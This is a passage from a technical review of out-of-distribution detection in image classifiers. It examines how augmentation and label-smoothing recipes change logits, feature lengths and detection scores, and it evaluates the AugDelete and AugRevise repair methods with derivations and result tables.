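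Krumpl and colleagues added four ViT-B/16 networks in an appendix, all trained on ImageNet-1K alone but with different methods. The transformers classified more accurately than the ResNet-50s but did not detect unknown images any better. KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score still worked well on the transformers, while the scores that reshape activations did much worse than on the ResNet-50s. Four networks are too few for a separate variance analysis, and because both architecture and training differ from the ResNet-50s, the comparison can't separate their effects.

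In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 16 scores on a wider set of 44 downloaded networks, including transformers and convolutional networks. They report FPR95 averaged over OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets, where guessing gives 95%. ASH averaged 90.7% and MSP 52.7%, and ASH beat MSP on only one network, a ResNet-50 trained with contrastive learning. On another ResNet-50, which has 80.9% accuracy and may be torchvision's v2 network, FPR95 was 72.0% for MSP, 95.9% for energy, 99.4% for ReAct and 49.5% for the Mahalanobis score.

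Two of their networks are ViT-B/16s trained on ImageNet-1K alone. One uses AugReg, a selected combination of augmentation and regularisation, and the other uses DeiT3, a later recipe that gives much higher accuracy. The table gives their FPR95 figures:

| Recipe | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | ReAct | KNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 79.2 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 65.5 | 49.6 |
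| DeiT3 | 85.1 | 59.7 | 82.3 | 88.4 | 66.1 | 51.5 |

DeiT3 detects better by 4.6 points under MSP, but worse by 22.7 points under energy and 32.2 under ReAct. The recipes differ little under the two distance scores. RegMixup showed the same pattern in the ImageNet-200 benchmark, on a different architecture and at a smaller scale. The two networks probably differ in other ways too, such as input image size, so the table doesn't show that augmentation caused the change.

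Distance scores can also depend on the training recipe, through the lengths of the feature vectors. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis score missed 58.2% of the NINCO images on a Swin transformer with 87.1% accuracy, but 31.3% on an AugReg transformer with 84.5%. On the Swin network, images with short feature vectors got high scores whether or not their class was known. Scaling all feature vectors to length one before computing the distance cut the Swin network's miss rate to 31.3%, and it improved the average result on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were AugReg transformers, whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

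The best evidence that strong augmentation can help comes from *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024), an earlier survey of 296 transformers. Of these, 222 came from a systematic grid of training settings, so many pairs differ in only one setting. For the transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K, stronger augmentation mostly improved detection of NINCO images under both MLS and the Mahalanobis score. With MLS, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88, a very different pattern from the falling side of the ResNet-50 curve.

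The transformers below trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K and differ only in the strength of augmentation during the first stage. The figures are their published AUROC on NINCO.

| Augmentation | Accuracy | MLS | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 89.0 | 91.7 |
| Light, lower setting | 82.9 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| Light, higher setting | 84.4 | 91.0 | 94.3 |
| Medium, lower setting | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.0 |
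| Medium, higher setting | 84.4 | 90.3 | 94.1 |
| Strong, lower setting | 84.0 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Strong, higher setting | 83.9 | 90.0 | 94.6 |

Every level of augmentation beat none under both scores. Under MLS, the gain peaked at 2.0 points with light augmentation and shrank to 1.0 at the strongest setting. Under the Mahalanobis score, the stronger of the two here, the gain reached 2.9 points at the strongest setting and was larger than under MLS at every setting but the weakest. Each row is one network, so differences of a few tenths between neighbouring rows mean little. The table has no MSP column, so it doesn't allow a formal test of whether the gains from augmentation and post-hoc scoring add.

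Transformers may benefit more because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images and overfit more easily, so augmentation has more room to improve them. That would reconcile this result with the one from Krumpl and colleagues, whose plain ResNet-50 was already a good classifier.

A training setting that barely affects detection of the unfamiliar objects in NINCO can greatly change detection of synthetic images. In the grid of Müller and Hein, one transformer had an FPR95 of 31.9% on NINCO and 0.0% on the 17 synthetic unit tests under the Mahalanobis score. A second network, identical except for a learning rate three times as high in the final stage of training, had 34.1% on NINCO and 48.1% on the unit tests. The two networks had similar accuracies, 84.5% and 83.9%, and MLS solved the unit tests on both. An average that combines photographs with synthetic images, like the one in the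 ResNet-50 survey, can therefore move by several points because of such a setting.

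## How augmentation changes the logits and features that scores read

Newer training recipes can lower the AUROC of energy and ASH by tens of points on a ResNet-50 while barely affecting KNN, and AugMix can improve detection more when the score is stronger. A post-hoc score depends on the trained network only through its internal values, mostly the logits and features, so both patterns must come from how training changes those values.

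### Spurious cues and the gains

Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps by making a network rely less on spurious features, which are patterns that correlate with a label in the training photographs but are unrelated to its meaning, such as fine high-frequency detail. If most dog photographs show a lawn, a network can learn that green grass is evidence for "dog", and a car parked on a lawn then gets a high dog logit. An augmentation that changes colours makes green a less reliable clue, so the network has to rely more on the dog itself, and the car activates the network less.

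They offer this as one possible explanation but did not test it. A direct test would compare networks trained with and without an augmentation to see whether it lowers activations more on unknown images than on known ones.

The closest thing to such a test is in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, where Xiong and colleagues measured how much each ingredient of the newer torchvision recipe changed the largest logit on ImageNet-200, separately for known and unknown images. TrivialAugment and random erasing, which alter only the image, hardly changed it for either group. This doesn't support the hypothesis, but it isn't strong evidence against it, since neither ingredient improved detection on ImageNet-200. CIFAR-10 would be a better place to look, because TrivialAugment improved detection there by more than four points.

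The ResNet-50 survey in *One Model, Many Behaviors* allows another indirect check. It includes three networks that Yingwei Li and colleagues trained on pictures combining the shape of one image with the texture of another, labelled by shape, by texture, or by both. Texture is a typical shortcut for ImageNet classifiers, so under the hypothesis the shape-trained network should detect unknown images best. It averaged 88.26%, compared with 89.03% for the texture-trained network, 87.72% for the network trained on both, and 89.07% for the plain network. These differences are about as large as those between near-identical networks in the same survey, so discouraging texture seems to have made no clear difference to the average.

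Whether unknown images activate a network less than familiar ones also seems to vary from network to network. Müller and Hein compared the lengths of feature vectors in a range of downloaded networks and found that unknown photographs from NINCO often had longer vectors than ImageNet's test images. Only artificial images, such as noise, tended to have short ones. Wang, Vaze and Han had found the opposite for photographs.

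### Soft labels and the largest logit

The explanation for the losses is on firmer ground, because part of it follows from the classification loss. The label weights sum to one, so the cross-entropy can take this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k = -\sum_k y_k z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

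Each gradient descent step pushes logit $k$ up in proportion to $y_k - p_k$. For the true class, $y_k$ is 1 with an ordinary label and 0.9001 with label smoothing of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ over 1,000 classes.

| Predicted probability of the true class | Push with an ordinary label | Push with a smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.09 |

With an ordinary label the push gets weaker but never stops, because softmax never reaches exactly 1. With a smoothed label it reverses once the network is more than 90.01% sure. At the best fit, the true class has probability 0.9001 and each of the other 999 has 0.0001. Since the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, the gap is

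$$\ln\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} = \ln 9001 \approx 9.1$$

The same calculation gives a best-fit gap of 7.5 for 200 classes and 4.5 for 10. With ordinary labels no finite gap is best, and in practice only weight decay and the end of training limit how large the gap grows.

This limits a difference between logits, whereas MLS uses the largest logit itself. The two are nearly the same because the loss gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero across classes, so they can't change the average of the last layer's class weights. Weight decay shrinks that average, so the mean logit usually stays close to zero. A true logit that is 9.1 above 999 equal ones is then about 9.1.

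Xiong and colleagues formalise the slower growth in their Proposition 4.1. They consider one training step from the same network under two losses and compare how far the largest logit rises. The difference is proportional to the difference between the two gradients, which for label smoothing is

$$\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, that is 0.0999, which matches the constant gap between the two columns above up to rounding. The proof assumes that the largest logit belongs to the true class. If the network misclassifies the image, smoothing pushes the largest logit up very slightly, because the wrong class gets a small share of the label.

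They claim the same inequality for mixup, but that part of the proof is weaker. It replaces the mixup loss with a first-order approximation, under which the gradient difference for the largest logit $z_m$ is

$$(1 - p_m) + p_m \sum_{k} p_k (z_k - z_m)$$

Xiong and colleagues conclude that this quantity is never negative. With two classes, it is 0.12 at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 but −0.10 at 0.9 and 0.1, and the sign changes when the larger probability is about 0.78. They argue that the terms are close to zero for confident correct predictions, but those terms are negative and add up over many classes. The approximation therefore doesn't show that mixup slows the growth of the largest logit on images the network already classifies confidently.

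A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. A blend of 95% dog and 5% cat looks almost like a clean dog image to the network, but the best-fit gap between its dog and cat logits is only $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. For a CutMix image that is three quarters dog, the gap is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Training on many such images, each with a different second class, should discourage large logits on clean images too. This is only a plausibility argument. Better evidence comes from measurements on ImageNet-200, where both label smoothing and the combination of mixup and CutMix clearly lowered the largest logit.

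### When smaller logits change the ranking

Smaller logits harm MLS if the largest logit shrinks proportionally more for known images than for unknown ones. Proposition 4.2 addresses whether this happens. If every image's largest logit shrinks by the same factor, MLS is not harmed.

Suppose the largest logit is 10 for an image of a dog, a known class, and 8 for an image of a car, an unknown one. If augmentation lowers the dog's logit by 40% and the car's by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, and the detector now ranks the car as more familiar. A second car with a logit of 7 would drop to 5.6 and stay below the dog. In general, if augmentation lowers the largest logit by a fraction $r_i$ for known images and $r_o$ for unknown images, a pair changes order when the unknown image's original logit was between $(1-r_i)/(1-r_o)$ and 1 times the known image's. In this example, that range is 75% to 100%.

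The proposition states that if $r_i > r_o$, AUROC can only stay the same or fall, and that the loss grows with

$$\frac{r_i - r_o}{1 - r_o}$$

which is 0.25 in the example. The proof requires the known images' largest logits to be non-negative, which Xiong and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet-200. It also treats the two drops as constants. They extend it to drops that vary between images, but only when every known image loses proportionally more than every unknown one. Real networks are unlikely to be that tidy, so the proposition describes an idealised case.

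Xiong and colleagues found that, on real images, label smoothing and mixup lowered the largest logit more for known images than for unknown ones. This result is empirical, but the gradient suggests a reason. Training acts directly on known images, and ordinary labels would have pushed their logits highest, so a limit on logits affects them most. Unknown images get high logits only as a side effect of this training.

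Krumpl and colleagues saw the corresponding pattern on ImageNet-1K. With iNaturalist as the unknown images, the distributions of the largest logit for known and unknown images became progressively narrower and overlapped more, going from the plain network to those trained with mixup, CutMix and then TorchVision 2.

The results for different smoothing strengths also suggest that logit size is not what matters. On ImageNet-200, raising the smoothing from 0.10 to 0.50 lowers the best-fit gap from 7.5 to 5.3, yet AUROC under MLS rose slightly.

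### Why energy can fall further than the maximum logit

Proposition 4.2 is about MLS and doesn't explain why energy did so much worse than MLS on torchvision's v2 ResNet-50. A likely reason is that energy sums the exponentials of all the logits, and the largest one dominates only if it is large enough. With 1,000 classes, if all the logits except the largest are zero, they add 999 to the sum. A top logit of 15 adds about 3.3 million, so the others hardly matter, but a top logit of 7 adds only 1,097, about as much as all the others combined.

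Smoothing also gives the wrong classes equal probabilities, and so equal logits, at the best fit. The network isn't trained to do this for unknown images. The table shows invented logits for two images, with 1,000 classes. The dog has a top logit of 7 and 999 logits of 0. The car has a top logit of 6, 500 logits of 2 and 499 of −2.

| | Largest logit | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (known) | 7 | 0.52 | 7.65 |
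| Car (unknown) | 6 | 0.10 | 8.33 |

MSP and MLS rank the pair correctly, but energy doesn't, because the car's 500 moderately positive logits together outweigh the dog's higher top logit. Label smoothing by itself also hurt energy more than MLS on ImageNet-200, which fits this explanation, but no experiment here isolates the effect of the small logits.

ReAct and ASH compute an energy score as their last step, so they would have the same problem even if their changes to the features still worked as intended.

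### Blended images as stand-ins for unknown ones

Unlike label smoothing, mixup also blends two images into a new one. Xiong and colleagues compared the network's largest logit on these blends with its largest logit on clean known images and on unknown ones. As they raised the second image's share from 0 to 0.5, the blends became easier to tell from clean images and harder to tell from unknown ones, so by this measure a strongly blended image behaves much like an unknown one.

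Training with mixup made clean and blended images harder to separate. Xiong and colleagues infer that it will probably make known and unknown images harder to separate too, because blends resemble unknown images. Their inference agrees with the entropy measurements of Pinto and colleagues, and would explain why RegMixup, which keeps clean images in every batch, can improve detection.

The inference may fail because two groups of images can have similar largest logits for different reasons. A blend of dog and cat contains evidence for two known classes, while a car may contain evidence for none, so a network could learn to recognise blends without getting better at recognising cars as unknown. The comparison covers only the largest logit, so it can't show whether blends and unknown images are also close together in feature space.

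### Schemes that keep the label

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix keep the one-hot label on every altered image, so the loss gradient for the true-class logit is still $p_k - 1$ and no finite logit minimizes the loss. The model gives the true class a lower probability on a distorted image than on a clean one, so the gradient pushes its logit up more strongly. These schemes therefore don't inherently limit the largest logit, which is consistent with the small effect of TrivialAugment and random erasing on ImageNet-200.

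AugMix's consistency loss doesn't add a limit either, since it is zero whenever the network's three outputs agree, even if all of them give "dog" a probability of 0.999.

This explains why such schemes avoid the losses that come from soft labels, but not why they gain, or why PixMix lost 3.57 points under ASH on ImageNet-1K far-OOD. Neither Xiong and colleagues' logit measurements nor Krumpl and colleagues' feature measurements cover AugMix, RandAugment or PixMix. The best hint, though indirect, is that AugMix gained more on near-OOD under ASH than under MSP, which suggests that it left the activation pattern at least as suitable for ASH as before. PixMix seems to have made the pattern less suitable for ASH on far-OOD.

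### What happens to the features

Krumpl and colleagues measured the features of four ResNet-50s on ImageNet's test images. They used five statistics:

- Total variance measures how widely the images' feature vectors spread around their average.
- The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions. If the variance is equal in four directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 4, and if it is all in one direction, the ratio is 1.
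- Sparsity is the share of activations below 0.001.
- The mean and standard deviation of the feature vectors' lengths show how strongly images activate the network and how much this varies.

They published the values relative to TorchVision 2. The table converts them so that the plain network is 1.

| Statistic | Mixup | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
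| Effective dimension | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.04 |
| Sparsity | about 1 | about 7 | about 100 |
| Mean length | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of length | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Krumpl and colleagues describe features that become steadily more compressed and sparser from the plain network to TorchVision 2. The effective dimension doesn't follow this trend. It falls with mixup and CutMix but doubles with TorchVision 2, perhaps because each image uses fewer features and different images use different ones. TorchVision 2 combines many ingredients, so these figures can't show which of them made its features sparse.

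Some of the compression is probably harmless. Multiplying every feature vector by 0.76 would reduce the variance to $0.76^2 \approx 0.58$ of its original value, which is almost exactly what happened with mixup. CutMix and TorchVision 2 kept more variance than uniform shrinking would leave (0.32 against 0.23, and 0.24 against 0.12), so their feature vectors became more varied relative to their length.

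The lengths also varied more relative to their mean. Their standard deviation divided by their mean was 1.5 times the plain network's for mixup, 1.7 times for CutMix and 2.2 times for TorchVision 2.

### Clipping, pruning and nearest neighbours

ReAct relies on known images producing even activations and unknown images producing spikes. Krumpl and colleagues plotted each feature's average activation and found that this pattern changes gradually from the plain network, through mixup and CutMix, to TorchVision 2.

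Sparse features could make clipping hurt detection instead of helping it. In the small network from earlier, the cat logit is the sum of the first three features and the dog logit is the sum of the last two. Suppose new training concentrates a dog's evidence in one feature, giving (0, 0, 0, 0, 2.0), while a car has (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6). The energy scores are 2.13 for the dog and 1.65 for the car, so the dog correctly scores higher. Clipping at 1 doesn't affect the car, but it removes some of the evidence for the dog and lowers its score to 1.31, below the car's.

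ASH-S can fail because of its multiplier $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ is the total activation before pruning and $s_2$ is the total after it. On a plain network, this multiplier is usually larger for known images. But if a known image keeps 95% of its total activation after pruning and an unknown image keeps 60%, the multipliers are 2.9 and 5.3, so ASH-S amplifies the unknown image more.

Both examples are hypothetical. The sparsity figure is a ratio for known images only, so it doesn't show how sparse the activations are on unknown images. Since no share can exceed 100%, a hundredfold increase means that at most about 1% of the plain network's activations on known images were near zero.

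Shrinking the feature vectors has no effect on KNN, which uses only their direction. Training can still hurt KNN if it changes those directions, as the drop in KNN's detection performance with CutMix on ImageNet-200 suggests. Xiong and colleagues argue, based on KNN's smaller drops, that soft labels affect the logits most and that the effect weakens as it passes back through the network to the features. They therefore try to repair a network by retraining only its last layer.

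### Feature lengths and the Mahalanobis score

Shrinking all features uniformly also leaves the Mahalanobis score unchanged, because its estimate of their spread shrinks with them. The score is vulnerable to variation in feature length, which Müller and Hein studied in *Mahalanobis++* on models including the AugReg and Swin transformers.

The score's assumption of bell-shaped class clouds has a testable consequence when the features have many dimensions. Vectors from such a cloud should have nearly the same length, close to

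$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu \rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is its total variance. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the clouds they had fitted to the Swin network, and their lengths hardly varied. The lengths of the real training features varied far more, both within classes and between them. For the AugReg transformer, the real lengths behaved roughly as the assumption predicts.

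They also tested whether all classes have the same spread by comparing each class's variance with the overall variance in random directions and averaging the squared relative difference. This average is 0 if all classes match and 0.25 if every class has 1.5 times the overall variance in every direction. The table shows it alongside the FPR95 on NINCO for four networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, before and after scaling all feature vectors to length one.

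| Network | Accuracy | Deviation, before | Deviation, after | FPR95, before | FPR95, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, AugReg | 84.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/16, AugReg2 | 85.1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 86.7 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |

The deviation distinguishes AugReg from the other three but doesn't predict their FPR95. AugReg2 has a smaller deviation than DeiT3 and SwinV2 but a higher FPR95 than either.

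Müller and Hein showed how strongly the Swin network's score depends on the length of the feature vector by multiplying the vectors of unknown images by a constant and leaving those of known images unchanged. Doubling the vectors brought the false positive rate to zero. Halving them made the detector accept every unknown image, as did setting them to zero.

The same weakness explains some failures on the synthetic unit tests. Plain-coloured images produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors. With the ordinary Mahalanobis score, a ConvNeXtV2 network failed 5 of the 17 tests, SwinV2 failed 10 and a CLIP-pretrained transformer failed 14. After normalisation, all three passed every test.

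Across all 44 networks and the five OpenOOD test sets, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helped more on near-OOD, where the average fell by 9.6 points, than on far-OOD, where it fell by 6.1. Only two AugReg transformers and the ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, which may be torchvision's v2 network, got worse on average.

That ResNet-50 is a useful test because TorchVision 2 had the least uniform feature lengths measured. Normalisation lowered its FPR95 on near-OOD from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it on far-OOD from 32.2% to 43.0%. On this network, the lengths therefore seem to have helped the score detect far-OOD images, even though they made it worse on near-OOD ones.

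AugReg and AugReg2 come closest to isolating the effect of the training recipe. Both are ViT-B/16 networks that started from an AugReg checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but AugReg2 used a different learning rate and different augmentations in the final training on ImageNet-1K. AugReg2 is slightly more accurate, yet its feature lengths vary much more, and it misses more than twice as many NINCO images under the ordinary Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein don't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the augmentations, and they don't explain why the AugReg recipe produces such well-behaved features. Normalisation cut the difference between the two networks from 38.5 points to 10.2, so most of the final training's effect on the Mahalanobis score seems to have come through the feature lengths.

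## Experiments that try to repair the loss

If soft labels harm detection mainly in the last layer, a user should be able to undo the damage without retraining the whole network. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong and colleagues tested this with AugDelete, and they also proposed AugRevise, a modified recipe for training networks from scratch.

### Retraining only the last layer

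AugDelete takes a finished network and changes only its last layer:

1. Run the training images through the network once and store their features.
2. Freeze everything that produces the features.
3. Continue training the last layer on the stored features with ordinary labels, without label smoothing, mixup or any other augmentation.

Xiong and colleagues ran the third step for 15 epochs, which takes little compute because each epoch trains a single linear layer. Using 10% of the training images was enough to improve AUROC substantially on a ResNet and a Swin-T, and AUROC levelled off at 20 to 30% of the images.

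The table gives AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD on ImageNet-1K. "Repaired" means after AugDelete.

| Score | ResNet-50 v1 | ResNet-50 v2 | v2 repaired | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63 | 77.01 | 81.61 | 79.78 | 83.39 |
| MLS | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 | 75.92 | 85.85 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | 81.83 | 70.70 | 86.41 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | 81.70 | 65.45 | 86.36 |
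| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | 77.54 | 71.07 | 80.10 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 | 82.46 | 82.46 |

AugDelete doesn't change the features, so whatever it recovers was lost in the last layer. On the ResNet-50, it recovers all of the loss under MLS, 97% under energy and 93% under ASH. KNN scores can't change because they don't depend on the last layer. Accuracy fell only from 80.92% to 80.31%, still four points above v1.

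With AugDelete, NNGuide recovers just over half of its loss and stays nine points below its v1 result. Its similarity term depends directly on the features, and AugDelete does not change the features learned with the v2 recipe.

The recovery under MLS is also incomplete. The repaired network matches v1 on average only because it is 2.2 points better on near-OOD and 2.1 points worse on far-OOD. Its FPR95 under MLS is worse, at 63.1% against 53.0% for v1.

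ASH and NNGuide also lose their advantage over MSP on the repaired ResNet-50. On v1, ASH beats MSP by 3.3 points and NNGuide beats it by 6.1. On the repaired v2 network, ASH is level with MSP and NNGuide is four points worse. Compared with v1, the repaired network is one point better with MSP but 2.3 points worse with ASH, so its gain does not stack with ASH.

On the transformer, by contrast, energy and ASH trailed MSP before the repair and lead it by three points afterward. Evidently the transformer's features still contained the information these scores depend on, and the scores had trailed only because of the last layer.

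### How much of the damage is in the features

On ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues applied AugDelete to networks that each used one ingredient of the v2 recipe. The table gives average AUROC under MLS.

| Recipe | Before | After | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.01 | 86.72 | – |
| Label smoothing | 84.00 | 84.86 | 29% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 85.09 | 85.80 | 37% |
| Full v2 recipe | 81.96 | 86.35 | 87% |

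The plain network, which serves as a control, had nothing to repair and still lost 0.3 points, so retraining itself lowers performance slightly.

AugDelete recovers most of the loss from the full recipe but only about a third of the loss from a single label-based ingredient. This is hard to reconcile with the KNN results, where label smoothing lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so the features seemed almost intact. One possible explanation is that KNN uses only the direction of a feature vector, while the last layer also responds to its length, so smoothing could have damaged the lengths without affecting KNN. Another is that AugDelete starts from the old last layer, and 15 epochs may be too few to undo the effect of smoothing on it.

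On CIFAR-10, the smoothed and mixup networks overtook the plain one after AugDelete, with near-OOD AUROC under MLS of about 90% for both, against 88.0% for a plain network with the same retraining. The soft-label recipes had therefore produced better features than plain training, as the KNN results on CIFAR-10 also suggest. But the repaired v2 network (92.57% near, 94.86% far) did no better overall than an unrepaired network trained with TrivialAugment alone (92.15% and 95.28%), so leaving out the label-based ingredients works as well for detection on CIFAR-10 as adding them and then repairing the last layer.

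Retraining the whole network without augmentation doesn't reliably beat AugDelete, which retrains only the last layer. On the v2 ResNet-50, full retraining raised far-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points over AugDelete and left near-OOD AUROC almost unchanged. On Swin-T, it was more than three points worse than AugDelete on both near-OOD and far-OOD.

The results also vary between architectures. AugDelete raised AUROC under MLS on all eight v2 networks that Xiong and colleagues tested, but the repaired WideResNet-50 stayed 3.6 points below its v1 version on average. The repaired MobileNetV2 lost two points of accuracy, which made it less accurate than its v1 version.

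The largest improvement over a plain network is in a small supplementary test on the timm library's ResNet-50 with the A1 recipe. AugDelete raised that network's average AUROC from 81.81% to 89.60% under energy and from 82.43% to 88.14% under MLS. The energy result is almost seven points higher than the v1 network's. So a heavily regularised recipe can produce features that suit logit scores very well, and high accuracy doesn't in general require the weakness that the v2 recipe still shows under NNGuide. These results cover only one network, and Xiong and colleagues call them preliminary.

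### AugRevise: a recipe with a separation loss

AugRevise keeps TrivialAugment and random erasing, drops label smoothing, and replaces ordinary mixup with the RegMixup loss plus a term that controls the scores of clean images relative to those of blended images. After training, it applies AugDelete to the last layer.

Let $q$ be the larger of the two images' shares in a blend $\tilde x$, so $q$ is 0.5 for an equal blend and 0.9 for a 90:10 one. The added term, the virtual separation loss, is

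$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vs}} = -(1-P_\lambda)\log(1-P_v) - P_\lambda \log P_v$$

with

$$P_v = \frac{e^{S_{\text{energy}}(\tilde x)}}{e^{S_{\text{energy}}(x)} + e^{S_{\text{energy}}(\tilde x)}}, \qquad P_\lambda = \frac{q}{q+1}$$

This has the form of a two-class cross-entropy, so it is lowest when $P_v = P_\lambda$. Rearranging gives the gap it aims for:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(\tilde x) = \ln\frac{1}{q}$$

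Under the published formula, the clean image should score 0.69 higher than an equal blend and 0.11 higher than a 90:10 blend, but Xiong and colleagues describe the target as a ratio of $1/q$ between the two images' largest logits. If a clean image has a largest logit of 14, a ratio of 2 would put an equal blend at 7, while the formula puts it at about 13.3. The formula also penalises too wide a gap between clean and blended images.

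The loss helps, though the formula doesn't fully explain why. In the AugRevise experiments, the largest logit separated clean images from blends better after AugRevise's version of mixup than after RegMixup, and the blends became harder to tell from truly unknown images. The blends are therefore closer stand-ins for unknown images, and the network has learned to score blends below clean images.

The table compares the ways of mixing on ImageNet-200 under MLS, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD. (The mixup row uses the ablation result instead of the misprinted one.)

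| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.01 | 46.90 | 86.37 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 85.09 | 54.68 | 86.86 |
| RegMixup | 86.98 | 48.03 | 87.58 |
| RegMixup with the separation loss | 87.73 | 42.09 | 87.28 |
| Full AugRevise recipe | 87.88 | 41.72 | 87.67 |

The gain over plain training is under one point of AUROC but about five points of FPR95. Almost all of the gain comes from the mixing method, and the rest of the recipe adds 0.15 points. Putting label smoothing back lowers AUROC to 87.17%.

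The separation loss also makes AUROC much less sensitive to the blending strength $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ went from 0.2 to 10, AUROC stayed between 87.3% and 87.7%, while RegMixup's varied by more than five points.

On ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-50 trained with AugRevise for 100 epochs reached an AUROC of 84.77% under MLS, 1.7 points above v1. Its accuracy was 77.70%, better than v1 but three points below v2, which was trained for 600 epochs. Fine-tuning the v2 network with AugRevise for ten epochs gave nearly the same AUROC (84.61%) and an accuracy of 79.86%, but FPR95 was about five points worse than after training from scratch.

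### Whether AugRevise's gain adds to better scores

Xiong and colleagues tested AugRevise with six scores on four benchmarks, so its gain over the plain network can be calculated for each score. The figures average near-OOD and far-OOD results.

| Known classes | MSP | MLS | Energy | ASH | KNN | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +4.12 | +4.72 | +4.77 | +4.75 | +3.16 | +8.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | +3.49 | +3.33 | +3.75 | +3.65 | +2.59 | +3.67 |
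| ImageNet-200 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.09 | +1.12 | +0.46 | +1.49 |
| ImageNet-1K | +4.16 | +1.75 | +2.16 | +1.67 | +1.92 | +0.49 |

All 24 gains are positive. Of the six augmentations that Zhang and colleagues tested on the standard ImageNet benchmarks, only AugMix also improved results under every score. On the CIFAR sets, the gain adds to those from energy, ASH and NNGuide. On ImageNet-1K, it adds only partially to the gain from each score, and it tends to be smaller for scores that did better on the plain network.

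The gains from training and scoring therefore overlap on ImageNet-1K. The best of the six scores beats MSP by 6.1 points on the plain network but by only 2.4 on the AugRevise network, where MSP, MLS and energy are nearly equal at about 84.8%. This makes the choice of score less risky, but it also means a better score adds less.

### The claim of best results

Xiong and colleagues conclude that AugRevise outperforms earlier methods in both detection and accuracy. Their ImageNet-1K comparison reports AugRevise with four scores, but AugMix and RegMixup only with MSP. Zhang and colleagues had already tested the same AugMix network with ASH, and Xu and colleagues also report results for it with scores stronger than MSP.

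| Training and score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, MSP | 77.49 | 86.67 | 82.08 |
| Plain, ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 86.96 |
| AugRevise, NNGuide | 80.90 | 93.44 | 87.17 |
| Plain, SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 | 88.95 |
| AugMix, ASH | 82.16 | 96.05 | 89.11 |
| AugMix, SCALE | 83.55 | 95.99 | 89.77 |

AugRevise with NNGuide scores five points above AugMix with MSP but two points below AugMix with ASH. A plain network with SCALE, which needs no retraining, does better than AugRevise on both groups.

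The comparison has a complication. For the same plain ResNet-50, Xiong and colleagues report an average of 83.97% for ASH and Zhang and colleagues report 86.96%. Neither group names the ASH variant it used. But *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Guglielmo and Masana, lists all three variants on OpenOOD's plain networks, averaged over the individual OOD sets. Weighting the near and far averages by the number of sets in each group puts the older figures on the same scale:

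| Known classes | ASH, Xiong and colleagues | ASH-P | ASH, Zhang and colleagues | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 85.48 | 85.44 | 88.71 | 88.75 | 89.68 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.08 | 88.02 | 89.29 | 89.24 | 90.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.93 | 89.47 | 77.42 | 77.50 | 82.90 |

Xiong and colleagues therefore almost certainly used ASH-P, and Zhang and colleagues used ASH-B. Zhang and colleagues tuned the pruning share on validation images, but the share that Xiong and colleagues used is unclear. On ViT-B/16, Xiong and colleagues' ASH result (67.0% on this scale) is far from the 22.3% that Guglielmo and Masana give for ASH-P, so the settings must differ at least there. The best share depends on the network. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes another post-hoc score, found that pruning 90% worked best for ASH on most ImageNet architectures, but 50% worked best on an EfficientNet.

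ASH-P, which does no rescaling, is only 1.4 points better than the energy score on the plain ResNet-50. AugRevise's gain of 1.67 points under "ASH" was thus measured with a weak version of the method. None of these studies combines AugRevise with ASH-B, ASH-S or SCALE, so it could still match AugMix if its features suit rescaling.

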